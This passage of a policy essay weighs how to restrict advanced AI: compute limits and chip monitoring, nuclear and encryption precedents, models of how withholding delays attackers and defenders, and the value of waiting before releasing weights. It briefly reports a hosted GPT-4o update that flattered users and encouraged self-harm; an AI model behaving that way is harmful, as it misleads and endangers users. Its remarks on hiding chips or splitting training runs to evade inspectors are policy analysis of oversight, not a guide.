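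Training compute is easier to control because a chip that is fully occupied with one job can't do another. Chips are also physical objects that a government can count, tax or seize, and large clusters of them need a lot of electricity and cooling. The supply still depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. China is developing its own supply, so an agreement would need its cooperation.

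This control matters more when training methods are widely known. If only two laboratories knew how to train a powerful model, governments could concentrate on those two. Once the methods are public, any organisation with enough chips and engineers could train one, including organisations that inspectors don't know about, so the coalition has to monitor chips wherever they are.

### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

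A limit on training compute restrains an ability only while the compute needed for that ability stays the same. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

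It would fall below MIRI's limit after about 2.6 years. Nobody would have broken the rule, but a developer could then legally build a model as capable as one that had needed a hundred times the permitted compute. The result depends heavily on how fast research continues:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
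| 36-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | 1.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 11.4 years |

The coalition could lower the limit every year, but it would soon have to supervise very small computers. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. At sixfold yearly gains, after about three and a half years one unmonitored rack with that many chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model within a year, which now takes a large data centre.

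That forecast is probably too pessimistic. Small developers seem to gain less from new methods than large ones do, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. Researchers also need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work, so controlling chips should slow the improvement in methods too. But better methods would still weaken a limit on training over time, which is why MIRI wants to limit research as well. If governments could cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the same limit would last more than four times as long.

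Limiting research is much harder than limiting large training runs. The contest that produced Muon used eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, and someone could work out a better algorithm on paper. To enforce a ban, the coalition would have to rely on laws, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and it would probably miss a lot of banned research. It would also have to decide which efficiency research is dangerous, even though much of it also makes ordinary AI cheaper to run.

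Some of the research that would undermine monitoring is already public. In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights on chips spread across three continents, and it has published the method. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, well under MIRI's main limit. Splitting the work this way is less efficient than using one data centre, because exchanging results over slower connections takes time, but better versions of the method could help someone hide a large training run among many small sites.

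### Hidden chips, enforcement and cost

The most serious practical objection to the treaty may be that so many AI chips have already been sold. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At 40% of top speed, 80 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. A developer could therefore reach the prohibited level in a year by hiding about one chip in 190,000.

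A bigger violation would need more chips, but still a small share of the total. If inspectors missed one chip in a thousand, 15,000 H100s would remain outside their control. Those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. They would draw around 20 megawatts, as much as a small town, and someone would have to build the site and connect it to the grid. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing such a facility, but far less chance of finding 80 chips in an ordinary office building.

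Whether the agreement could work depends partly on which violations matter. A secret run just above 10²⁴ would not produce a model near today's frontier, so the coalition might tolerate some mistakes at first. This margin for error would shrink as methods improved. If governments controlled new chip production, the hidden stock would also slowly shrink as old chips broke down and became inefficient relative to newer ones.

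The treaty would also be hard to enforce. Each government would have to believe that its rival wasn't running a secret military project, and let foreigners inspect some of its own most sensitive computers. Countries outside the coalition could try to attract researchers and chips. MIRI's draft provides for pressure on these countries, with force as a last resort. The threat of force might deter them, but it could also start the kind of conflict the agreement is meant to prevent.

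The proposed treaty would require very large sacrifices. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, and many of those investments were made on the assumption that models will keep improving. Companies could still earn money by running existing models, but society would lose whatever medicines, discoveries and cheaper services the banned models would have produced. People who think superintelligence is likely to kill everyone will consider these losses worth accepting, but those who put the risk much lower have good reason to object, especially since the agreement would also require long-term surveillance of researchers.

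Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. But if governments wait, they will have more chips to find and more public methods to deal with. At the sixfold rate, a coalition that began a year later would need a limit one-sixth as high to keep the same ability out of reach, and a limit one thirty-sixth as high after two years. With the lower limit, it would also have to monitor laboratories and small companies that an earlier agreement could have left alone.

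## Earlier attempts to take back nuclear and encryption knowledge

MIRI's treaty is meant to restrict a technology after thousands of people have learned how to build it. Governments have faced that problem before with nuclear weapons and encryption, which makes messages unreadable to anyone without the key. Nuclear weapons are still hard to build after 80 years of books about them, partly because building them takes skills that the books leave out. Strong encryption spread so easily after 1991 that the US government had given up most of its export controls by 2000.

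### Why two sociologists thought the bomb could be forgotten

In the 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that it is largely wrong to say, as people often do, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They accepted that textbook physics would survive, but argued that weapons designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which disappears when they die unless they have trained successors. If every country stopped designing weapons for long enough, a government that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work.

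The full argument, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, begins with the first bomb. Physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear material. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

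MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By then they had computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted they still needed judgement, which they learned by working beside senior colleagues. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about 50 good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80. Another had tried to write a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

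The designers had a motive for saying that their work depended on experience and judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the need for experience is a good argument for more tests. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. That makes the testimony fairly believable, at least for the sophisticated weapons these people had worked on.

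### How long later programmes took

If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. MacKenzie's chronology shows the opposite:

| Country | Start | First bomb | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
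| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb from documents supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said his staff had to redo all the American calculations and experiments.

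Besides documents, Britain had more than 20 members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. But none had seen every part of the project, and knowing what the finished product should look like wasn't enough to make it. In 1944 British officials had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers.

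These durations are weaker evidence than they look, because every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design. Some countries were also poorer than the United States or in less of a hurry. MacKenzie acknowledges both points and declines to estimate how long the design alone would take. He also acknowledges that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill is very hard to re-create.

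Livermore is a cleaner comparison, because its staff had American material and could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly, and it had no success until 1955. But the laboratory had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so some of the failures came from trying ambitious designs of its own.

### Objections to the argument

In the 1960s Livermore tested how much an outsider could do with public information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons, and gave them only unclassified sources. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. This is good evidence that the ideas were already public, but the three never had to manufacture anything, and manufacturing had caused the Soviet and British teams much of their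 trouble.

A more serious objection is that the world has become better at manufacturing. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who studied 21 national programmes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, told MIT News in *3 Questions* (2014) that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as once-exceptional tools became ordinary. Running a research programme remained hard, but only Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed for that reason.

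Kemp's figures also show that copying a design can take longer than developing one independently. Pakistan's centrifuge effort used plans that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen from a European company. The plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years, while simpler machines that countries developed themselves took an average of two. A competent country could apparently re-create the missing skill quite quickly if it chose a design within its abilities.

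MacKenzie gives further reasons for caution. Everyone now knows that the bomb is possible, which encourages a team to keep going after failures. Civilian nuclear power preserves some of the relevant skills. A government or group might also settle for a cruder weapon than any known programme has tried to build. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of lasting disarmament, which would also require changes to institutions, materials and the meaning people attach to nuclear weapons.

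A weaker claim than "uninvention" is still defensible. Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. The delay gives other governments time to notice the programme and respond.

### What it cost to make Fogbank again

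The US government later lost some of its own manufacturing skill by accident. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. The work required Fogbank, a classified material that the government had made in the 1980s. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left.

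The NNSA saw the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute for Fogbank. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The agency also temporarily moved money away from the pilot plant, and it dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

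In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to fix the production of Fogbank
- $23 million to develop a substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited

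In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. By then it was making Fogbank that it considered at least as good as the original. Two months earlier, in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), the Center had blamed the delay on poor management and warned against mistaking it for a loss of expertise.

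GAO's account partly supports both views. The lost skill created the risk, and bad management made it expensive. The overrun was small, at about 3% of the NNSA's 2006 estimate of $2.7 billion for the whole W76 programme. But the agency had already allowed two years for relearning the process, so the one-year delay understates what it had lost. The Fogbank case suggests that an organisation can lose a difficult skill within about 20 years of stopping, and that a rich and determined one can recover it in a few years.

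Organisations can also try to keep knowledge from being forgotten. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes several programmes to preserve its weapons knowledge and teach it to new staff.

### How PGP spread, and how the controls fell

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to let ordinary people encrypt their email. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. At the time, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence.

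Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending the first version of PGP to two friends on 5 June 1991. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used around the world. The other posted it to bulletin boards around the United States and to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. The second friend marked the Usenet post "US only" at Zimmermann's request, but computers in other countries could still copy it.

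Volunteers then improved the program. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, says version 2.0 came out in September 1992 with much better cryptography and in ten foreign languages. Some of its main contributors lived in the Netherlands and New Zealand, where American export law had little power over them.

Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether the Usenet post was an illegal export. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself. The prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They gave no reason in their letter to his lawyer, Dubois, so nobody outside the government can be sure how much PGP's spread influenced them.

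They also had a legal difficulty. Zimmermann had arranged for MIT Press to print PGP's source code as a book, and then sought a licence to export the book. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains that refusing the licence would probably have led to a defeat in court over free speech. But if people could lawfully send the code abroad on paper, it was hard to call sending it electronically a crime. A later version was also exported in print, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned its thousands of pages back into a working program.

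Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption method and its code without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999, holding that his source code was protected speech. The court withdrew its opinion a few months later to rehear the case, and the government changed the licensing rules before the rehearing took place. Phreak FM (2026) therefore overstates the effect of the Bernstein cases when it credits them with finishing what the fight over PGP had started.

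The government relaxed the rules in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the list of munitions to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls, and let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export consumer products of any strength to most countries after a single review. People who published source code only had to notify the government, a formality similar to the nearly automatic licence in China's draft.

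### Why working code abroad left little to protect

A copy of PGP worked as well as the original, and people could use it without understanding the mathematics or knowing anyone who had worked on the program. Programmers abroad could read the code and write their own versions. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so the export controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreign customers.

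Encryption programs also stay useful for a long time. An old one still protects messages if eavesdroppers can't break it, even if newer ones are better. Someone with the 1992 version of PGP could keep using it for years, so the government would have gained little by blocking its successor.

The controls did affect people who weren't looking for encryption. To satisfy the rules, American companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad, including web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one of these keys by trying possible values on borrowed computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. For several years, foreigners who relied on ordinary software had poor protection, though anyone could get good protection by downloading PGP. The controls therefore delayed strong encryption for casual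 users, who were probably of least interest to American intelligence agencies.

### Using a model and training the next one

Released model weights are much like PGP in that anyone who downloads them can use all of the model's capabilities without needing the developer's skill or permission. An old model falls behind newer ones in a way that PGP did not, but it remains good enough for tasks whose requirements don't change, such as translating a letter or writing a convincing scam.

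Training the next frontier model is more like running a weapons programme. It takes a large facility and a team that has done similar work before. GPT-3's imitators needed such a team, and DeepSeek kept one together. A laboratory can slow the spread of this kind of skill if it stops publishing.

Released weights also help people who want to train models, so the two activities are not completely separate. MacKenzie worried that if governments or terrorists could buy nuclear material, they might skip most of the work that had made earlier programmes so large. Starting from an open-weight base model is a similar shortcut, and it helped groups reproduce R1's reasoning cheaply.

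### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Nuclear skills can fade because governments are the only customers for nuclear weapons and can decide to stop buying them. AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers. When a laboratory stops publishing, its staff continue to train models in private, and so do its competitors. Secrecy can therefore slow the transfer of tacit knowledge, but it won't make anyone forget it. Of the measures discussed so far, only a treaty like MIRI's would stop people from practising, though it would still let developers train smaller models. They would probably keep most of their skills and lose mainly those needed to run tens of thousands of chips at once.

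People can also relearn AI skills faster than nuclear weapons skills. Nuclear tests were expensive and rare, and the United States has held none since 1992. An AI team can train many small models in a week and see immediately which changes helped. This is one reason to expect a capable newcomer to need months or a few years of practice rather than the decade that weapons designers described.

AI developers also write down more of what they know than weapons builders did. One of MacKenzie's sources admitted that weapons documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee that others could replicate the work, and that production workers learned to fill the gaps. A training program has to specify every step or the computer can't run it. Someone who stole a laboratory's code, data and experiment records would probably get more from them than the Soviet team got from Fuchs. The thief would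 still lack the judgement to decide what to try next, or what to do when a costly training run starts to go wrong.

People can also build tacit knowledge into equipment. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that at first only one gifted technician in each laboratory could get to work. Companies later built that skill into a machine that anyone with a little training can use. Public training software already contains some of the tacit knowledge needed to train AI models, which helps explain why the price of rebuilding GPT-2 fell so far.

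AI models may take this much further, because they can answer questions, write the code and suggest why an experiment failed. The weapons designers' programs did none of this for a beginner. Epoch AI's rediscovery test showed that models are still poor substitutes for an experienced researcher in some respects. But a team can benefit from a model that helps it avoid common mistakes, even if the model can't invent new methods.

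Montgomery doubts that AI and other new technologies will do much to spread nuclear weapons, because earlier advances ran into the same obstacles of skill and organisation. That scepticism is reasonable for weapons, which someone still has to manufacture, but it is less reassuring about AI itself, where most of the work is writing software and running experiments on computers. If a developer releases an open-weight model that can guide a new team through a large training run, that guidance will be as hard to withdraw as PGP was. The team would then mainly lack chips, money and the leading laboratories' newest methods.

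## What closing later still delays, and for whom

How long a new team lacks a laboratory's latest methods depends on how many other ways it has to get them. A laboratory that stops publishing its methods blocks only its own publications. A rival may still publish something similar, another group may rediscover the method, or somebody may leak it. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* formalizes this idea and treats different groups separately, because an intelligence agency has ways of getting a model that a small hospital doesn't.

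### How the routes add up

Commey considers an AI model that a laboratory has trained but not released. Other people can get the same capability only by finding a substitute, and nobody can say in advance when they will. Commey gives each possible route to a substitute a yearly rate. A rate of 0.5 means the route takes two years on average. The chance of success in the next month stays the same however long the search has lasted.

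People can use whichever substitute arrives first, so every extra route shortens the wait. If the routes are independent, their rates add, and the average wait is one divided by the total:

expected delay in years = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Each λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of one route. Suppose a laboratory's own publications would provide a substitute at a rate of 1.0 a year, rivals' releases at 0.8, rediscovery at 0.4, and leaks and distillation together at 0.3. The total is 2.5, so the expected delay is 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. These rates are invented, but they show how much each decision to close could achieve:

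| Situation | Total yearly rate | Expected delay | Chance of no substitute for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 29% |
| The laboratory closes | 1.5 | 8 months | 47% |
| Its rivals close too | 0.7 | 17 months | 70% |
| It had also been less open early on | 0.4 | 30 months | 82% |

In Bostrom's example, the leading developer needed six months for safety work. By closing alone, this laboratory raises its chance of having that time from 29% to 47%.

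A laboratory that closes while its rivals keep publishing adds a little over three months to the expected delay. If its rivals had already closed, the same decision would add ten months, because fewer other routes would remain.

The last row shows the case where the laboratory had published less in its early years, so that outsiders rediscover its methods at a rate of only 0.1. This would add only about three weeks to the delay while everyone is still publishing, but 13 months once the laboratory and its rivals have all closed. The delay lost to early openness could therefore go unnoticed for years and become large just when several laboratories decide that secrecy matters.

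The formula ignores the fact that rediscovery takes cumulative work. A team that has been trying for a year is usually closer than one that started yesterday, and DeepSeek could hardly have produced R1 in the week after OpenAI announced o1. The formula also ignores how closing may change the other rates, since people who can no longer read a laboratory's papers have more reason to distil its models or hire its staff. If closing raised rediscovery to 0.6 and leaks and distillation to 0.5, the expected delay would be 6.3 months instead of 8.

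### Who has to wait longest

Not everyone can use all four routes. People who can't train, steal or distil a model have to rely on public releases. In the example, they wait 6.7 months on average while everyone publishes and 15 months after the laboratory closes. If its rivals close too, they have no route left, though a well-equipped organisation can still expect a substitute in 17 months.

Commey mainly compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with defenders, such as small companies, public institutions and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. If the laboratory releases its model, both groups have it immediately. If the laboratory withholds it, the adversaries can expect to have the capability for longer than the defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster.

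The size of this advantage depends on how much weight one gives to the future. With a yearly discount rate ρ, a group whose substitutes arrive at rate λ has the capability for this share of all future time, counting later years for less:

λ / (λ + ρ)

In Commey's baseline, ρ is 0.35. The adversaries have a rate of 0.95, a wait of about 12.6 months and a share of 73%, while the defenders have a rate of 0.70, a wait of about 17 months and a share of 67%. The adversaries' advantage is modest and would disappear if defenders became as quick.

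As Commey acknowledges, this result follows directly from the assumptions. It is useful because people often defend secrecy by saying that it delays others, without asking who is delayed. But it doesn't show that releasing the model would be better. Restriction still delays the adversaries by about a year, and that delay may matter more than what the defenders lose.

A third group, opportunistic attackers, would use a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't look for a substitute. Commey measures how much release gives each group by the chance that, without release, the group would still lack the capability at a later date *t*. That chance is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group gets the capability by other means. After one year in the baseline, the chance is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. For opportunists, whose rate is close to zero, it is close to 100%.

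Release therefore helps casual attackers most, which is probably the best security argument for closing. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-2. The argument is much weaker for a state that already has its own model, because withholding another one doesn't reduce the state's abilities and may leave defenders with worse tools.

Adversaries may be slower than defenders to find substitutes. If defenders found them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after a year as to defenders'. If an AI model is far more useful for attacking than for defending, release can also help adversaries more even when they were about to get a substitute anyway.

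### When early access gives defenders a head start

A laboratory can also give its model to selected defenders first and release it publicly later. This helps only if defenders finish protecting their systems before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. After a flaw in a program is found, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it.

Commey derives the chance of success from three numbers. The defenders' deployment rate is μ (mu), the adversaries' substitution rate is λ, and the period of exclusive access lasts τ (tau) years:

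chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders beat the adversaries if the laboratory never releases the model. The second part lowers that chance to account for the end of exclusive access. At Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for substitution, the defenders succeed 60% of the time with six months of early access, 70% with a year, and only 72% even with unlimited time.

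If the defenders worked twice as fast, six months of early access would succeed 80% of the time. In this example, helping defenders install corrections faster improves the odds more than giving them another six months. The difference is larger when defenders are slow. With a deployment rate of 0.5 and a substitution rate of 4, a year of early access has an 11% chance of success, and extending it would barely raise that chance.

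Nobody seems to have measured these rates for a real release. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes reports of software flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. The White House said work had begun, but not how quickly anyone was installing the fixes. Without these rates, a laboratory can't know whether early access is protecting anybody or just giving a few organisations a better model.

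### How far the best policy depends on the assumptions

Commey compares four policies: hosted or otherwise controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. The comparison covers the benefits of wider use, the harm from both kinds of attacker, and the added harm of an irreversible mistake. Safeguards on open weights may still deter people who don't know how to remove them or won't make the effort.

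In the baseline, early access for defenders comes out slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. The best length for it is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so this shouldn't be read as a recommendation. Commey then varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy came first. The middle column below uses the main ranges for the inputs, and the last column uses wider ones:

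| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 44% | 33% |
| Early access, then public release | 31% | 24% |
| Controlled access | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 7% | 11% |

These percentages depend on the ranges one chooses and are not the chances that each policy is right. The share for controlled access nearly doubles when the ranges widen. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 8% of the time. Someone who wants to defend secrecy or openness can therefore get that answer by choosing plausible-looking inputs.

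In these results, controlled access wins 2.5% of the time in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. The share of cases in which it wins falls from 25% to 13% as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, and from 32% to 7% as the benefits of openness increase. Knowing how much good and harm ordinary users would do is therefore at least as important as knowing how fast a determined adversary could catch up.

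A laboratory's own interests may conflict with what is best for everyone. If it earns money from hosted access, it may withhold too much, because the resulting loss of protection falls on outsiders. A company that releases weights to undercut its rivals may release too much, because other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible act

Commey's comparison assumes that the planner knows the likely costs and benefits when choosing a policy. A developer often expects to know more later, which gives it a separate reason to wait before releasing something it can't recall. The economists Arrow and Fisher developed this argument for projects that might damage the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) explains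 it with the example of a piece of land. An owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later, but once the owner builds on it, nobody can restore what was there.

The same reasoning applies to publication. Suppose that publishing a model is worth 10 now or 9 later, because the benefits start later. There is a 20% chance that the model would cause a harm of 60, and waiting would reveal whether it does. The two choices are then worth:

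- Publishing now: 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2
- Waiting: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

In the second case, the developer publishes the model if it turns out to be safe and withholds it if it doesn't. The whole 7.2 comes from learning this before deciding, because a developer that had to make a permanent decision now would do best never to publish, which is worth 0. Fisher shows that the chance to learn before deciding never has a negative value, because the decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

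Waiting can still have costs, though, and one of them is that somebody else may publish in the meantime. If that happens before anyone knows whether the model is harmful, the world gets the later benefit of 9 and an expected harm of 12, for a total of −3. With a chance *s* of this happening, waiting is worth:

7.2 × (1 − s) − 3 × s = 7.2 − 10.2s

In this example, the argument that someone else will publish anyway justifies immediate publication only if the developer is about 90% sure that someone else will do so before the uncertainty is resolved (*s* ≈ 0.9). When *s* is between 0.7 and about 0.9, waiting has a negative value, but publishing immediately is still worse.

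The rates from the earlier example show how long that might take. After the laboratory closes, the other routes have a combined rate of 1.5 if rivals still publish and 0.7 if they have closed. Treating any substitute as equivalent to someone else publishing, *s* is 1 − e^(−λt):

| Time needed to learn whether the model is safe | Value of waiting if rivals publish | Value of waiting if rivals have closed |
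|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | −0.7 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Publishing now is still worth −2, so waiting a year is worthwhile in both cases, but waiting two years is not if rivals publish. This calculation probably slightly undervalues waiting, because a private leak gives fewer people access to a model than a public release does.

The result also depends on the chance of harm. If that chance were below about 2%, publishing now would be better even if nobody else were going to publish, because the benefit lost by waiting would outweigh the expected harm avoided. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that developers invoke speculative risks to justify withholding their best models, and argues that restrictions need confident evidence. If those risks are tiny, the objection is sound. But a developer that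 is unsure whether the chance is 1% or 20% has good reason to find out before publishing.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from its guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. It also warns that waiting can itself do irreversible damage, as it may with climate change. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original 1974 argument assumed information would arrive whether or not the project went ahead. That may not be true of some facts about an AI model, because its developer may learn what people will do with it only after many people have it.

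A developer can partly solve this problem by hosting the model first. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recommend this staged deployment because it reveals unexpected uses while the developer can still respond. They contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. When users found that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered them excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosted access won't reveal everything, since users can't retrain the weights or remove every safeguard, but the developer can let selected testers try both privately.

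Any developer can gain from waiting before its next release, even if it published everything in the past. Its earlier publications reduce that gain by helping others produce a substitute while it waits. If its rivals have closed and it needs six months to learn whether the model is safe, waiting is worth 4.2 at a rediscovery rate of 0.4 and 5.4 at a rate of 0.1.

### How much harm a release adds

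If people could cause the same harm without a new model, the developer shouldn't count all of that harm against releasing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the additional part the marginal risk. They propose examining it in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
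3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined left out at least part of this analysis. They conclude that those studies couldn't by themselves show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

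In the example above, publishing now becomes the better choice if the release would add less than 14 of the original 60 in harm. The marginal-risk argument therefore succeeds if more than about three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway. If only half would, waiting is still better, because it would be worth 7.2 and publishing now would be worth 4.

The answer also varies with the type of misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They found that open models added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent. Open image generators let people without special skills make such pictures, and defences were poor.

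The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. It was based partly on a lack of evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way, and GLM-5.3 can now turn published security fixes into working attacks. This doesn't refute the method, which Kapoor and colleagues expected people to repeat as models improved. But a developer that releases weights based on the current assessment can't take them back when that assessment changes.

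Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next one. Ten developers could each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet together add a lot of risk. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework is not a complete rule for release decisions. It doesn't cover how to weigh risks against benefits, what people lose when a developer withholds a model, or dangers that nobody has thought of.

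### Whether openness is a one-way street

A developer that plans to wait might still be unable to resist the pressure to publish. In the bachelor's thesis *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, Reddel (2020) argues that openness has a built-in tendency to increase. Reddel uses the idea of path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices more likely or harder to reverse. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people kept using because they had already learned it.

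Reddel's mathematical model is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. An early run of red makes red more likely in later draws, although either colour can come to dominate. Reddel then changes the rules so that red, which stands for openness, gets extra balls. After enough draws, nearly every ball in the urn will be red.

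Reddel gives three reasons for this bias. Researchers and programmers value sharing, a developer that becomes more secretive risks a public backlash like the one over GPT-2, and nobody can reliably retract what is already public. To avoid ending up with maximum openness, Reddel recommends sharing safety techniques and organisational goals freely while sharing as little as possible of the science, source code, data and development tools.

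Events since 2020 have not supported the first two reasons very well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all became more secretive despite criticism, evidently because the commercial value of secrecy mattered more to them than the criticism did. Reddel had allowed for this, noting that the bias might be tiny or absent and that the urn reaches its final state only after unlimited time.

The third reason still holds, but only for what is already public, not for new releases. Path dependence therefore explains what a developer gives up with each release better than it predicts that the developer will keep releasing.

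### Opening in tiers

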